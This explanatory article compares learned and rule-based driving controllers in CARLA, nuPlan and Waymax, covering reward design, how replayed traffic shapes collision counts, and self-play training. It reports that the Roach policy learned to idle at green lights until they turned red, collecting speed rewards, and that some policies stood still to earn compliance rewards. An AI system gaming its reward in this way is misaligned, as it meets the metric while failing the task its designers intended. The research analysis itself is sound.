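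| Controller | Type | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | rule-based planner | 73 | 100% | 0.18 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.36 |
| PlanT | imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.43 |
| Roach | reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 2.42 |

CaRL drove 31 per cent faster than the planner (16.4 km/h against 12.5) and hit vehicles twice as often. This fits the usual reputation of learned controllers as faster but less safe, although discounting of future rewards was CaRL's only incentive to drive fast. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that slow driving may have helped the planner avoid collisions. The planner also had an unfair advantage, because it was given the type of each upcoming hazard and had special rules for some types.

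Roach, an older learned driver, does not fit a simple link between haste and crashes. Its reward gave it a reason to delay, yet its collision rate was nearly seven times CaRL's. Roach is rewarded for matching a target speed that a set of rules calculates, up to 6 metres per second. The target at a red light is zero, so a car stopped there gets the full speed reward. In training, the policy sometimes learned to wait at green lights until they turned red again.

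Roach had much less training, however, and a narrower view. Its input showed only 8 metres of road behind the car, which traffic at 80 km/h covers in about a third of a second. When Jaeger and colleagues gave their own policy a wider view, its vehicle collision rate fell from 1.41 to 0.91, although it also completed less of its routes. Increasing the training from 10 million steps to 300 million reduced the rate to 0.36. Together, the two changes cut the collision rate by about three-quarters while the reward stayed the same.

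In nuPlan, CaRL nearly closed the gap to the best rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, after 500 million training steps. On 1,118 test scenes with simulated drivers that react, CaRL scored 90.6 out of 100 and PDM-Closed scored 92.1. CaRL made slightly more progress. Its score for avoiding collisions was 97.1, compared with 97.9 for PDM-Closed, a difference small enough to be chance. CaRL took 14 milliseconds per decision and PDM-Closed took 104.

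Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version with twice as much training that added the terms for time to collision, comfort and speeding to the progress reward instead of multiplying by them, to match nuPlan's scoring formula. The total score in reactive traffic rose to 93.1, above the planner's, while the collision score stayed at 97.1. This fits less well with the case for multiplying, since it shows that an additive reward needn't produce more crashes, at least when collisions still end the episode. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same reward worked worse because policies got stuck standing still, which earns the full reward for speed-limit compliance, comfort and time to collision.

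### Struck by a recording

In CARLA, CaRL mainly fails by missing motorway exits or by being hit from behind by a car that runs a red light and doesn't react. CARLA's scoring counts these crashes as CaRL's fault. In the example that Jaeger and colleagues show, CaRL tried to get out of the way but accelerated too slowly. Faster acceleration would have helped in this common kind of rear-end crash.

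Simulations that replay recorded traffic produce crashes in which the policy's car is hit from behind, even when no driver is reckless. Suppose a person in the recording drove at 10 metres per second, with another car 10 metres behind at the same speed. In the simulation, a policy replaces the person and drives at 9 metres per second. The car behind repeats its recorded motion, so it closes the gap by 1 metre every second and hits the policy's car after 10 seconds. A real driver would have slowed slightly. The simulation records a rear-end collision, although the policy only drove a little more cautiously than the person.

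Replayed traffic can also act as a hidden time reward. RAD trained among recorded road users, and any contact with them brought a penalty and ended the episode. When the contact came from behind, additional training signals made faster actions more likely. The policy thus had an incentive to keep up with the recorded human driver's pace, although its reward had no speed term. Jaeger and colleagues describe the same effect in an earlier system penalized only for collisions and leaving the road. That system learned to drive because it also imitated people and because replayed cars would hit it if it stood still.

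Jaeger and colleagues avoided the worst of this in nuPlan by training without counting collisions that happened while the learned car was stationary. But a car moving at walking pace could still be blamed for a collision.

The choice of traffic model affects collision scores even for recorded human driving. When Jaeger and colleagues replayed human drivers' exact routes and speeds among the other recorded cars, the drivers scored 99.8 for avoiding collisions. The same driving scored 85.6 among simulated cars that followed a standard car-following formula. The replayed drivers couldn't respond to the simulated cars, which moved differently from the recorded ones. Interpreting a collision count from either kind of traffic requires checking who hit whom and whether either side could have reacted.

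### Learning among copies of itself

Self-play needs no recordings because one policy controls every road user in the simulation. The surrounding traffic therefore improves as the policy does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built for self-play with up to 150 road users in each world. Training used PPO and no human driving data, and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

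Each road user receives rewards for reaching its goals, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane, and penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh acceleration or jerk. The weights on these terms are random and differ between road users. Each road user has access to its own weights but not the others', so the policy has to handle neighbours that might be cautious or might run a red light. The described terms don't include a reward for speed, though discounting can still favour early arrival.

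Without any training on nuPlan, the policy scored 93.8 there in reactive traffic, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each of its 15 collisions in the 1,118 scenes:

- Nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car.
- Four involved pedestrians who didn't react and walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving.
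- Two happened because other road users ignored traffic lights.

They did the same for Waymax, a simulator based on recordings from the self-driving company Waymo, where the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. They attributed 104 to behaviour by simulated drivers that the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into the car, and 78 to scenes that began with a collision already under way. They judged the other five avoidable and the policy's fault. In one of these, the policy was trying to escape a simulated car approaching fast from behind.

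By this count, almost none of the crashes could be the kind the hypothesis about time rewards predicts. However, the researchers were judging their own system, and an outside reviewer might assign blame differently. Jaeger and colleagues add that the Waymax test gave the policy information about which lane the human had used, and this could make the task easier.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also let the policy drive among copies of itself, with less random disturbance and with every road user's weights set to favour safety. It averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. They compare this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers, and as little as 24,800 in San Francisco. The simulated cars had an easier task, because everyone around them drove carefully and had the same habits. The simulated distance and driving time also imply an average speed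 of only about 20 km/h.

### Changing one weight at a time

None of the three studies isolates the effect of a time reward. RAD adds reinforcement learning, collision penalties and training hints to a driver that had learned by imitation. CaRL differs from Roach in its reward, its view of the road and its amount of training. Jaeger and colleagues also ran a comparison that changed only the reward, but they replaced all of it, and which reward scored higher depended on the number of samples in each training update. With 256 samples, Roach's reward produced a driving score of 34 and theirs produced 21. With 1,024 samples, Roach's produced 2 and theirs produced 38.

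Researchers could run the missing experiment with Gigaflow. Its policy takes the reward weights as an input, so they can change one weight after training while keeping the network, data and traffic the same. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that lowering the weight on red lights made the policy more likely to run them. Training with a time reward of varying weight, then counting the crashes in which the policy's car strikes another at each setting, would test the rear-end hypothesis much more directly than comparing separate systems.

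*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a 2026 attempt to reproduce Gigaflow, confirms that changing the reward weights produces the intended variety of driving styles. Its policies didn't reach Gigaflow's performance, which suggests that Gigaflow's safety record isn't easy to match.

Other successors change what the policy sees and which road users it encounters. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps and that all its road users had the same kind of dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics, rewards and goals. *Pictura* (Yin, 2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) both study self-play with a camera-like view. The latter replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation in which a teacher corrects the learner in situations that result from the learner's own driving.

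Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that policies trained by self-play can learn conventions that work among themselves but are incompatible with people. For instance, if every copy of a policy has learned to allow for sudden braking before a merge, nobody gets hit in training, but a human driver following the same car might run into it. Crash counts from self-play can't detect this problem. They add a small amount of human driving data to prevent such mismatches, while *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the policy for staying close to a model of human driving.
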